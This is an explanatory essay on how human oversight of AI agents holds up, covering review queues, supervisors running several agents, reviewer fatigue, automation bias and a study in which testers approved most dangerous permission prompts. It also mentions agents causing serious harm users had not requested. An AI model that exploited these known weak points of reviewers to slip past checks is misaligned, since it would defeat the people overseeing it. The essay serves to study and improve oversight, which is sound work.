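AI shortens the wait only when the team is already busy, above 0.76 tasks an hour. Below that rate, the team has enough spare time that saving 9 minutes per task shortens the queue only a little, and the occasional long repair lengthens it by more than that. Above it, the manual team has so little spare time that each minute saved shortens the wait a lot.

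The harm at lower rates is small in this example. On average, a task waits at most about ten minutes longer with AI, but the human work on it takes nine minutes less, so the total time from arrival to the end of any rework increases by at most about a minute. The first version is ready sooner, because review takes half an hour instead of the hour needed for manual work. A heavier tail of repair times would make the disadvantage larger.

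#### Whether AI can rescue an overloaded team

At 1.1 tasks an hour, the manual team receives more work than it can do. Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI can stabilize such a queue only if review plus expected rework takes less human time than doing the task by hand:

*r* + *pm* < *t*

Here *r* is the review time, *p* the share of tasks in which an error escapes, *m* the average repair time, and *t* the time the task takes by hand. In the example, the left side is 0.5 + 0.15 × 2.33 = 0.85 hours, less than one hour. If errors escaped in more than about 21 percent of tasks, AI would add to the load, however quickly it produced the drafts.

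At 1.1 tasks an hour, the team also has to handle at least 61 percent of its tasks with AI to keep up. Just above that share, the queue is stable but extremely long, and in this example the wait is shortest if every task goes through AI. This result depends on treating all tasks as alike. A real team could give AI the routine tasks and do the unusual ones by hand.

If customers or auditors deal with the escaped errors, the condition may appear to hold in the team's own records even when total human time has risen.

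In the billing case, a small amount of rework makes the wait much longer if the reviewer does it herself. Suppose one change in 60 needs an hour of repair. Her average time per change rises from 6 minutes to 7, but the average wait rises from 18 minutes to 72. Her utilization rises to 87.5 percent, which alone would raise the wait to 49 minutes. The other 23 minutes come from the repairs being rare and long. With two hours of repair a day, reviews and repairs fill her entire 8 hours and the average wait keeps growing. A company could easily miss the cause, because with a one-in-60 chance per change, more than a third of days would have no repair.

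#### What the model leaves out

Bartolucci and Vivo chose their numbers to illustrate the mechanism and didn't fit the model to company data. Some of the model's simplifications overstate the effect of rework, and others understate it.

The model treats the whole team as one server. In a real team of five, a long repair occupies one person while the other four keep working, so rare long cases should lengthen the queue less than the model predicts. The model also adds the repair to the original review, as if the same person did both without a break. This second assumption makes little difference in the billing case. If the hour-long repairs arrive as separate jobs, the average wait is 66 minutes instead of 72.

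The model assumes random arrivals, so it underestimates waits in offices where work comes in bursts, such as at the end of a quarter. For such cases, Bartolucci and Vivo use Kingman's approximation, which replaces the 1 in the Pollaczek-Khinchine formula with the squared variation of the times between arrivals. If this value is 4 in the billing case, the 18-minute wait becomes about 45 minutes, the same as with very uneven review times.

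The model also leaves out fatigue, so ten minutes of review catch as many errors late in the afternoon as at 9 a.m. If tired reviewers miss more errors, the extra rework takes up more of their time and lengthens the queue. Demand is also fixed in the model, although in practice customers who wait too long may give up or send the same request twice.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

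*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when AI sends far more work to the same gate. It follows 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests (code changes that the company accepts) per engineer.

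Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. AI use accounts for only part of this increase. The study's main estimate of the increase linked to AI is 1.46-fold, and stricter statistical methods put the average effect of adoption lower. Regardless of the cause, the load per reviewer doubled, because the company's total volume grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

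If reviews had filled more than half of the reviewers' available time before, a doubled load would have created a backlog that grew without limit. This didn't happen, because the company changed how it reviewed:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
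| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Given these shares and 3.1 times the volume, roughly nine times as many pull requests as before received no human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved about twice as many as before, so most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment. This pattern fits Bartolucci and Vivo's prediction that reviewers check less as their queue grows, but it doesn't prove that reviewers looked less closely, because a silent approval can follow a careful reading.

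The overall waiting time at the company understated the wait for human review. He and colleagues measured the time from a developer's first saved change to the merge, and reported the 90th percentile, which one pull request in ten exceeds. For all merged pull requests, it peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For those that received a human review with a comment, it rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall figure improved because fewer pull requests received such a review, so a manager who watched only that figure could have concluded that reviewers had caught up.

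These times include coding as well as queueing. A comparison of pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size, separates the stages. After the goal was set, those labeled as written by AI took about 22 percent longer in total. They waited somewhat longer for a first human review, but most of the extra time came between that review and the merge. Adding reviewers might shorten the wait for a first review, but it wouldn't necessarily speed up the discussion that follows.

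The company's measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden surge in errors, but a high merge rate is weaker evidence of quality once reviews have become easier to pass. Bug-fix pull requests per developer also grew 2.6-fold, faster than those for new features, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or came from new AI code.

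They also did not measure how long repairs took, which one would have to know to use Bartolucci and Vivo's model. Two companies with the same number of reverted changes can have very different queues if repairs typically take ten minutes at one and two days at the other.

The company had a generous AI budget, many new projects and a public target, so other firms may not see the same increase or respond in the same way. Human review hasn't dropped everywhere, either. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Humans consistently reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate for pull requests written with AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors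 cause most of it.

In the billing case, doubling the volume to 120 changes a day would create 12 hours of review work in an 8-hour day. If 32 percent of the changes skipped human review, as at He and colleagues' company, the reviewer would still have about 82 changes to review, or 8.2 hours of work. To return to 75 percent utilization, she would also have to cut her average review time from 6 minutes to 4.4.

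## One supervisor and several agents

The billing changes arrive at the same rate however long the reviewer takes. But when a developer runs several coding agents, an agent that stops for an answer sends no more requests until she gives one, so she gets fewer requests if she is slow. Her queue can never be longer than the number of agents she has open, so the sign of overload is stopped agents rather than a long queue.

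### Fan-out

Robotics researchers studied this problem because they wanted one person to operate several robots at once. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich define fan-out as the number of robots a person can effectively operate. Their simplest example is a robot that takes a compass direction, drives until it reaches an obstacle, and stops. Its neglect time is how long the person can ignore it before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Interaction effort is roughly the time the person then spends getting it going again.

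Let *u* be the neglect time and *τ* the interaction time. One robot takes up a share *τ*/(*u* + *τ*) of the person's attention, and fan-out is the inverse:

fan-out = (*u* + *τ*)/*τ*

For a coding agent, *u* is the time it runs between stops. If an agent runs for 30 minutes and then needs 6 minutes of the supervisor's time, it takes up a sixth of her attention. The fan-out is then 6, with five agents running while she deals with the other one.

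A high fan-out isn't necessarily good. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, which raises the fan-out. A faster agent lowers it. If the agent does the same work in 15 minutes and the supervisor still needs 6 to check it, the fan-out falls to 3.5.

Longer runs raise the fan-out only if checking time grows more slowly than running time. In an earlier study of its own engineers, Anthropic reported that the number of actions Claude Code completed before needing human input had risen from about 10 to about 20 in six months. If that doubled the running time from 30 minutes to 60, the fan-out would rise from 6 to 11. If checking time also doubled, the fan-out would stay at 6.

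The supervisor's memory also limits how many agents she can manage. She has to keep track of what each one is doing, so interaction effort rises with the number of agents. If recalling what an agent was doing adds 3 minutes to each interaction, the fan-out falls from 6 to 4.3.

Fan-out can also help measure attention. An experimenter measures fan-out by giving someone more robots than she can use, counting at intervals how many are working acceptably, and averaging the counts. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood calculate interaction effort from fan-out and activity time, which avoids the guesswork of labeling screen recordings.

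### The machine-repair model

A fan-out of 6 depends on the agents stopping one at a time, but they may stop in clusters, much as the billing changes arrive. The standard machine-repair model from queueing theory allows for this. In the model, one mechanic looks after a fixed group of machines that break down at random. Here the agents are the machines and the supervisor is the mechanic.

Suppose a supervisor has two agents. Each runs for an average of 30 minutes before it stops, and she needs an average of 6 minutes to restart it, with both times varying at random. When both agents are running, one of them stops after 15 minutes on average. Over a long period, the agents go from none stopped to one stopped as often as they go back, so the time with one stopped is 6/15, or 0.4, of the time with none stopped. By the same reasoning, the time with both stopped is 6/30, or 0.2, of the time with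 one stopped. The times with none, one and both stopped are therefore in the ratio 1 : 0.4 : 0.08. She is free when both agents are running, which is 1/1.48, or 68 percent, of the time.

The same calculation works for larger groups:

| Agents open | Supervisor busy | Agents running on average | Idle share of each agent | Average wait before she starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0.8 | 17% | none |
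| 2 | 32% | 1.6 | 19% | 1 minute |
| 4 | 60% | 3.0 | 25% | 4 minutes |
| 6 | 81% | 4.0 | 33% | 9 minutes |
| 8 | 93% | 4.6 | 42% | 16 minutes |
| 10 | 98% | 4.9 | 51% | 25 minutes |

The idle share includes the time the supervisor spends on an agent, because the agent isn't running then either. With six agents, an average of four run instead of five, even though she is free almost a fifth of the time. Going from eight agents to ten raises the average number running by only about 0.25. That average can't exceed five however many agents she opens, because each 6 minutes of her time starts 30 minutes of running.

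The waits are much shorter than at a gate where requests keep arriving no matter how many are already waiting. With the same 6-minute average review time and a reviewer who is busy 93 percent of the time, the average wait in the billing case's open queue would be about 80 minutes. Here it is 16 minutes, because each stopped agent reduces the number of new requests.

Once the supervisor is nearly always busy, making the agents faster mostly increases the share of time they spend stopped. If all eight agents ran twice as fast and each request still took her 6 minutes, she would answer 10 requests an hour instead of 9.3, and the agents would be stopped 69 percent of the time instead of 42.

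### Three reasons an agent waits

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, divide the time a drone waits for its operator into three parts. It waits during the interaction while the operator works out what to do, in a queue while she deals with other drones, and when she hasn't noticed that it needs help. They attribute this last wait to a loss of situation awareness, which can come from boredom as well as overload.

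They add the queue and the unnoticed time, together *w*, to the fan-out formula. The wait during the interaction is already part of *τ*:

fan-out = *u*/(*τ* + *w*) + 1

The formula is hard to use because the wait depends on the number of agents. With six agents, the average wait in the table is 9 minutes, and the formula gives a fan-out of 3. With four agents, the wait is 4 minutes and the formula gives a fan-out of 4, which matches the number of agents. Queueing alone therefore lowers the fan-out from 6 to 4. If each request also goes unnoticed for 5 minutes, the fan-out falls to about 3.

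Unlike the other two waits, the wait caused by an unnoticed request takes none of the supervisor's time. Three agents may be waiting for her approval while she reads the news.

Cummings and Mitchell used a simulation in which one operator supervised four drones attacking time-sensitive targets. The operator watched the drones follow their planned routes, changed the plans after unexpected events, and sometimes had to give the commands to arm and fire. Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67 percent, mainly because of unnoticed problems. The drop was still 36 percent for highly automated drones that needed an operator only in exceptional cases. Removing most approval requests may therefore shorten the queue without making the remaining ones easy to notice. The distinction between the waits also applies to coding agents, but the percentages don't, because they are predictions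 for drones.

Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. In the table, four agents keep the supervisor busy 60 percent of the time, and a fifth would raise that to 72 percent. A company that applied this threshold would stop at four agents, even though the original formula allows six.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

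*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed figures on people who supervise several AI agents. The report, which Anthropic published in October, combines usage records, surveys and calendars with 17 interviews. By August 2026, the company's interactive agents (those that an employee directs) were working six hours for every hour an employee worked.

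According to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, agent hours are the running time of agents and their subagents (helpers an agent starts), including model computation and active tool use. Waits longer than 30 minutes don't count. The study assumes employees work 40 hours a week, which gives six agent hours per employee hour. If they actually work 60, the ratio is four to one. A six-to-one ratio doesn't mean that agents do six times as much work, since an agent can spend an hour on something a person would finish in ten minutes or never start.

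The ratio limits how much supervision each agent can get. Even if employees spent all their assumed hours on their agents, each agent hour would get at most 10 minutes of human attention. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* gives a ratio of 19 to one for the company's research organizations, where the maximum would be about 3 minutes.

Despite these hours, the agents spent 80 percent of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for human input, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. Diario TI specifies that the figure covers interactive sessions and describes the idle time as waiting for new instructions, which includes more than waiting at approval gates. An agent that has finished its task but is still open in a window is also waiting for new instructions, though it may not be delaying any work.

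Employees also use more of their sessions to manage agents, which the report calls meta-work. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes meta-work as setting up, directing and supervising AI systems. Meta-work rose from 10 percent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. Hochstein's *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026) gives examples such as building an agent that sorts requests from other agents, or having one agent review another's output. These percentages are shares of sessions, so they don't show how much of the working day employees spend managing agents.

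Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical staff would need half their work week to read everything the agents write. According to Hochstein, the calculation converts the average output per session to words at 0.75 words per token and assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

| Department | Hours to read one week's output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
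| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

A week has only 168 hours, so engineers must leave most of the output unread. But the estimate is a poor guide to how much oversight time the agents need. Much of the text may be intermediate work that nobody needs to read, and checking a contract clause or a piece of code can take far longer than reading it at 250 words a minute.

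### Opposite situations with the same idle share

Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is the bottleneck. The reading estimate and the ratio of agent hours to employee hours make this plausible, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that one employee described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention." But the 80 percent figure is weak evidence for this conclusion, because agents can be idle even when nobody is overloaded.

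Suppose a supervisor has five agents, each of which runs for 10 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of her time. She helps them in turn without a break. Each agent gets her attention once every 50 minutes. It spends 10 of those minutes running, 30 waiting in the queue and 10 being helped, so it is idle 80 percent of the time.

Suppose someone starts one agent at 6 p.m. and goes home. It finishes at 9 p.m. and waits until she returns at 9 a.m. The agent has been idle for 12 of 15 hours, also 80 percent, but the wait took none of her attention.

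The relation behind both cases uses *ρ*, the supervisor's utilization, and *N*, the number of agents open. She restarts *ρ*/*τ* agents a minute, and each then runs for *u* minutes, so *ρu*/*τ* agents are running on average. Therefore:

idle share = 1 − *ρu*/(*Nτ*)

With five agents, equal running and interaction times, and a supervisor who is always busy, the result is 1 − 1/5, or 80 percent. But many other combinations give the same result, including some in which *ρ* is close to zero.

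The 30-minute rule complicates both examples. If Anthropic applied it to the idle share as well as to agent hours, the overnight wait and the 40 minutes that each of the five agents spends stopped would drop out of the figures. Shorter cycles avoid the problem. If each of the five agents runs for 5 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of the supervisor's time, each is stopped for 20 minutes at a time. A single agent could also run for 5 minutes and then wait 20, because its supervisor is finishing a report and takes only the last minute to answer. The agents' logs would look identical, but the first supervisor is busy with agents all the time and the second only 4 percent of the time.

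Meetings probably cause some of the idle time at Anthropic. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the median employee spends 20 percent more time in meetings than a year ago, and an agent that needs an answer during a meeting may have to wait until it ends.

A model can be inactive for most of a run even without a person in the loop. *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) describes a night in which one agent managed others, approved their plans and merged their code. The agents built 11 features of Blahunka's iPhone app, one at a time, in 14.6 hours, but the model was working for only 26 percent of that time. The rest included tests, builds and idle time between messages. After a few changes, the next run produced twice as many features. By the definition Diario TI gives, Anthropic's figures count active tool use as agent work, so they would have shown more activity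 for the same night.

### What to record beside the idle share

The supervisor's utilization helps show whether agents wait because she is overloaded or because she is away. If she is busy nearly all the time, shorter checks or a second supervisor would increase output, while more agents would only lengthen the queue. If she is mostly free, an alert or checking the queue more often may be enough. Her time in meetings and on other work needs a separate entry, because it explains why agents wait even when she spends few minutes on them.

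The number of open agents matters because a supervisor can lower the idle share just by closing some. In the example with five agents, she could close three and still be busy every minute with the other two, if the times were perfectly regular. Output would stay the same, and the idle share would fall from 80 to 50 percent. The three tasks would still be waiting, but on a list of unstarted work.

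The cost of an idle agent depends on the value of the work it holds up. Hochstein notes that the Anthropic report doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. With five agents, three are in the queue at any moment. If each agent's delay costs $20 an hour, the queue costs $60 an hour, but if the agents are tidying old code and each delay costs $1 an hour, it costs only $3. The requests may do little to help the supervisor tell which delays are expensive. An engineer quoted by Hochstein complained that agents ask for trivial help as urgently as they ask for help with a real emergency.

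A company can estimate all three quantities by sampling. At 100 random moments in a week, software could count the open and stopped agents and ask the supervisor whether she is working on one of them and what the stopped ones are holding up. The second question will be harder to answer, but if she usually says "nothing", she doesn't need to hurry.

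## How reviewers' attention declines

The queue models leave out fatigue, a word that people often use for at least four different effects that can lower a reviewer's catch rate:

- The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection of rare signals as a period of monitoring goes on.
- The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, even in a fresh reviewer.
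- Alarm fatigue is the decline in response to alerts when most of them turn out not to matter.
- Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, often because the system is usually right.

Suppose the billing reviewer approves a wrong tax rate at 4 p.m. She may be tired after seven hours of checking changes, or she may not expect a wrong rate because she hasn't seen one in weeks. She may be ignoring warnings after dismissing 20 irrelevant ones that day, or she may trust the AI because its last 500 rates were correct. A break might help if she is tired, but it won't change her belief that wrong rates almost never occur.

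### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell signals from noise, helps separate these causes. Suppose a reviewer feels some degree of suspicion about each request and stops it when her suspicion passes a threshold. Dangerous requests make her more suspicious on average, but some harmless ones look worse than some dangerous ones. She will miss more dangerous requests if she gets worse at telling the two kinds apart (a loss of sensitivity) or if she starts to need more evidence before stopping a request (a higher threshold).

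In the standard model, suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both kinds of request. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Let *k* be the threshold, measured from the average harmless request, and Φ(*x*) the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. Then:

catch rate = Φ(*d*′ − *k*)

false-stop rate = Φ(−*k*)

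The false-stop rate is the share of harmless requests that she stops.

| Reviewer | *d*′ | *k* | Catch rate | False-stop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| With a stricter threshold | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2% |
| With lost sensitivity | 1 | 1 | 50% | 16% |
| Alert, but approves half the requests unread | 2 | 1 | 42% | 8% |

In this example, a stricter threshold and a loss of sensitivity both cut the catch rate to 50 percent, and only the false-stop rate distinguishes them. A clearer display or a rest may restore sensitivity, while correcting a stricter threshold requires changing what the reviewer expects to find or which mistakes she tries to avoid. If she approves half the requests unread, neither remedy helps until she opens them. An analyst would also misread her record, because the formulas would give a *d*′ of 1.2 and a stricter threshold even though she judges the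 requests she reads as well as before.

### Time on task

According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to study why airborne radar operators missed German submarines. In his best-known experiment, people watched a plain clock face for two hours. The hand moved in small equal steps and occasionally made a larger jump, which they had to report. Detection fell by 10 to 15 percent in the first half hour and then declined more slowly.

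*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of about 75 years of this research, reports that Mackworth could reduce or eliminate the decline with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A company that responds to missed faults by reminding reviewers to be careful is therefore using the remedy that failed in Mackworth's original experiments.

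Psychologists still disagree about whether watchers lose sensitivity or adopt a stricter threshold. Two 1963 experiments had opposite results. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity usually fell. Critics replied that most watchers raise almost no false alarms to begin with, so their false-alarm rate can't fall much further. A stricter threshold then shows up only as fewer detections, which looks like lost sensitivity.

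To test this, the critics had people pick out words for four-legged animals and added some words for other animals, which were easier to confuse with the targets. When they compared responses to only these two kinds of word, the loss of sensitivity disappeared but the stricter threshold remained. A reanalysis of another large experiment pointed instead to lapses, periods in which people stopped attending. Klein and Feltmate accept that some measured losses are artifacts but think rejecting them all is unwarranted. The same problem affects approval logs, because people who refuse almost nothing have a false-stop rate near zero.

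The speed of the work also seems to matter. A review from the 1970s found that sensitivity declined only in tasks where items arrived at least every 2.5 seconds or so and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. The 1995 analysis found declines in a wider range of tasks. The billing reviewer gets a change every 8 minutes, which is far slower than one item every 2.5 seconds. Someone who approves every tool call behind the billing changes gets one every 12 seconds, which is somewhat closer to that rate.

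### Rare faults

People searching images for a target miss it more often when targets are rare. When Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50 percent to 1 percent, the share of targets missed rose from 7 percent to 30 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Airport screeners and radiologists also look for rare targets. In North America, only three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer have it.

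*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications between searches in which targets were rare and searches in which about half the images contained one. When targets were rare, people set a stricter threshold for reporting one, by 1.8 standard deviations on average (confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell images with a target from images without one, didn't change reliably. The shift in threshold did not differ reliably between professionals and novices.

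The size of the shift is less certain than the interval suggests. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible results came with usable data, and smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when journals favor striking results.

A stricter threshold can be a sensible response to rarity. Suppose a reviewer wants to make as few mistakes as possible and counts a missed fault and a needless stop equally. She should then stop a request only when it is more likely to be dangerous than harmless. If a share *b* of requests is dangerous, the best threshold is:

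*k* = *d*′/2 + ln((1 − *b*)/*b*)/*d*′

With a *d*′ of 2 and equal numbers of dangerous and harmless requests, the reviewer's threshold *k* is 1 and she catches 84 percent of the dangerous ones. If only one request in 100 is dangerous, *k* rises to 3.3 and she catches 10 percent, though she is as alert as before and makes fewer mistakes overall. To keep her threshold at 1, missing a dangerous request would have to count 99 times as much as stopping a harmless one. An employer that measures reviewers by speed and complaints from colleagues gives them the opposite incentive.

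Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Reviewers at approval gates seldom get such immediate feedback, so laboratory figures may overstate the effect on them. But they could still learn to expect no problems, more slowly, when a month passes without complaints about a change they approved.

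Some misses may come from lapses of attention rather than a stricter threshold. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of trials. They attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If this also happens at approval gates, instructions about how cautious to be would do little to help reviewers whose minds are wandering.

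The effect has proved hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's team tried, including slower responses and two people searching together. The only one that helped was short bursts of searching with common targets and feedback. Afterward, people found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms, as one would expect from a looser threshold. Caruso and colleagues cite another experiment in which a forced delay did reduce the shift, so it is unclear whether a delay on the "approve" button would help.

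### False alerts

Hospital monitors produce so many alarms that staff can't treat each one as an emergency. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from 461 adults in intensive care. Trained nurses judged 12,671 of the heart-rhythm alarms and found that between 3.3 and 68.7 percent were accurate, depending on the type. *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise*, by a colleague of Drew, reports that 77 beds produced more than 2.5 million alarms in a month, or about 1,000 per bed per day.

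Accurate alarms can still be useless if they require no action. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports that fewer than 23 percent of intensive-care alarms call for an intervention. A nurse who waits for more evidence before responding behaves much like the reviewer with a stricter threshold.

More alarms don't necessarily slow the response to serious ones. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, examined 396,011 alarms in three Swedish hospitals. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm high-severity alarms and 132 seconds to confirm low-severity ones. An additional 128 alarms an hour lengthened the response to severe alarms by one second, while fewer than five additional alarms an hour did the same for minor ones. Staff evidently kept distinguishing between the two, although confirming an alarm doesn't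 prove that anyone examined the patient.

#### Drug alerts and repeated reminders

Software that warns doctors about drug interactions and overdue tests resembles an approval gate more closely, because it interrupts a decision and requires a click. Earlier research cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) found that clinicians override 49 to 96 percent of such alerts. Many overrides are justified, so a high override rate, like a high approval rate, doesn't by itself show carelessness.

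Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for why clinicians accept fewer alerts, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians. If alerts overload people, clinicians who get more alerts, or more that are useless, should accept a smaller share. If people become desensitized, acceptance of a new alert should peak soon after its launch and then decline.

The results supported overload as the explanation. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept each one, so two extra reminders would roughly halve acceptance. Acceptance also fell by 10 percent for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw did not affect acceptance. Acceptance of six newly launched reminders did not decline over time,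 although Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which the response rate to a new alert fell from about 50 to about 35 percent over 36 weeks.

These are comparisons between clinicians, and those who received more reminders may have differed in other ways. Still, they suggest that a company should first remove repeated prompts. If a coding agent asks eleven times to run the same test, the ten repetitions may make the developer less likely to read the next prompt, a request to delete a folder.

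#### Browser warnings

People who see a browser security warning must also decide whether to proceed with something that may be dangerous. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded more than 25 million of these warnings in ordinary use. Chrome users clicked through about 70 percent of warnings about a site's security certificate, while Firefox users clicked through 33 percent. In both browsers, users clicked through less than a quarter of malware and phishing warnings.

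Certificate warnings often result from harmless configuration errors, so people had reason to treat them differently from malware warnings. The browsers' designs and their users may both contribute to the gap between them. Whatever explains the gap, people who dismiss one kind of warning almost automatically can still heed another.

### Trust in a system that is usually right

Automation bias occurs when a reviewer uses the machine's judgment in place of her own. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish it from anchoring, in which people who see an AI's decision before forming their own view become more likely to agree with it. Both are likely at an approval gate, because the reviewer nearly always sees the finished proposal before forming a view.

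In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check despite a hidden defect in two. The instructions explained that the check covered only basic functionality.

Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects (39 percent). In 34 of the 43 cases in which they missed one, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so confidence was almost useless as a warning sign. Time spent was a better sign. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into fixing it.

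Successful reviewers also spent a smaller share of their time typing, so an idle cutoff that is too short could discard much of the reading time in which they catch errors.

The experiment doesn't isolate automation bias, because nobody reviewed the same code without an agent or a passing check. Some defects were hard to catch, and success ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another. A company could measure the bias by giving reviewers identical changes, some labeled as the AI's work with all checks passed and others unlabeled. If trust causes the misses, reviewers should catch fewer defects in the labeled changes.

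### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic reported the most direct test of approval prompts in its August 2026 post defending the decision to make auto mode the default. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect.

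The automated check judged the same commands:

| | Automated check stopped it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Chance can't explain a difference this large. The table also shows that the testers would have added little to the automated check. They stopped 15 percent of the commands it caught but only 5 percent of those it missed, so adding them to the check would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

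Testers stopped about 17 percent of obviously dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's catch rate did not decline. But most of the testers' failures had little to do with session length. They would still have approved 83 percent of the dangerous commands if their catch rate had stayed at its early level.

#### What could explain the decline

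Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people early and late in a session and don't track any one person's attention over time. Anthropic doesn't report assigning session lengths at random. Testers who click quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt while careful readers are still on their twentieth, which would leave few careful readers in the late group.

Suppose careful testers always stop 30 percent of dangerous commands and hasty ones always stop 3 percent. If half the early group is careful, it stops 16.5 percent. For the late group to stop 5 percent without any change in anyone's attention, only about 7 percent of its testers could be careful. Such a large change in who remains seems unlikely to explain the whole decline, but it could explain part of it. A study could largely settle how much it explains by randomly assigning the dangerous command's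 position before each session and counting everyone who drops out before reaching it.

Anthropic also gives no false-stop rate for the testers, so the data can't show whether they lost sensitivity, set a stricter threshold or stopped reading. Suppose they refused 3 percent of harmless prompts early on, which together with a 17 percent catch rate gives a *d*′ of 0.93. The late catch rate of 5 percent would then have a different explanation depending on how many harmless prompts they still refused:

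| Explanation | Late false-stop rate |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity fell to 0.24 | 3% |
| The threshold became stricter | 0.5% |
| Testers read only 29% as many prompts as before | 0.9% |

Reliably telling a rate of 0.5 percent from one of 0.9 percent would take many thousands of prompts, so response times would be a more practical way to find out whether people had stopped reading. Lost sensitivity is probably the least likely of the three explanations, since the commands were clearly dangerous.

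#### How far the result applies

The testers were probably less careful than a developer whose database is at risk, because they had no project of their own to lose. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The people in Yan's experiment refused 60 percent of excessive requests, which were far more common there. The low-prevalence effect would predict this gap between 60 and 13.6 percent, although the wording and the participants also differed.

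Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, so an independent replication would be valuable. The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of sessions in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

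### Do radar and X-ray studies apply to approval gates?

Unlike Mackworth's watchers, who couldn't slow the clock or look at a jump again, a reviewer can reread a billing change for as long as she likes. According to Klein and Feltmate, the psychologist Donald Broadbent had concluded by 1971 that detection doesn't decline when signals stay in view. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* similarly distinguishes the fleeting signals of vigilance experiments from medical images, which remain until the viewer moves on. This is a strong reason not to apply Mackworth's figures to approval gates. They fit better where someone watches an agent work and can press a stop button.

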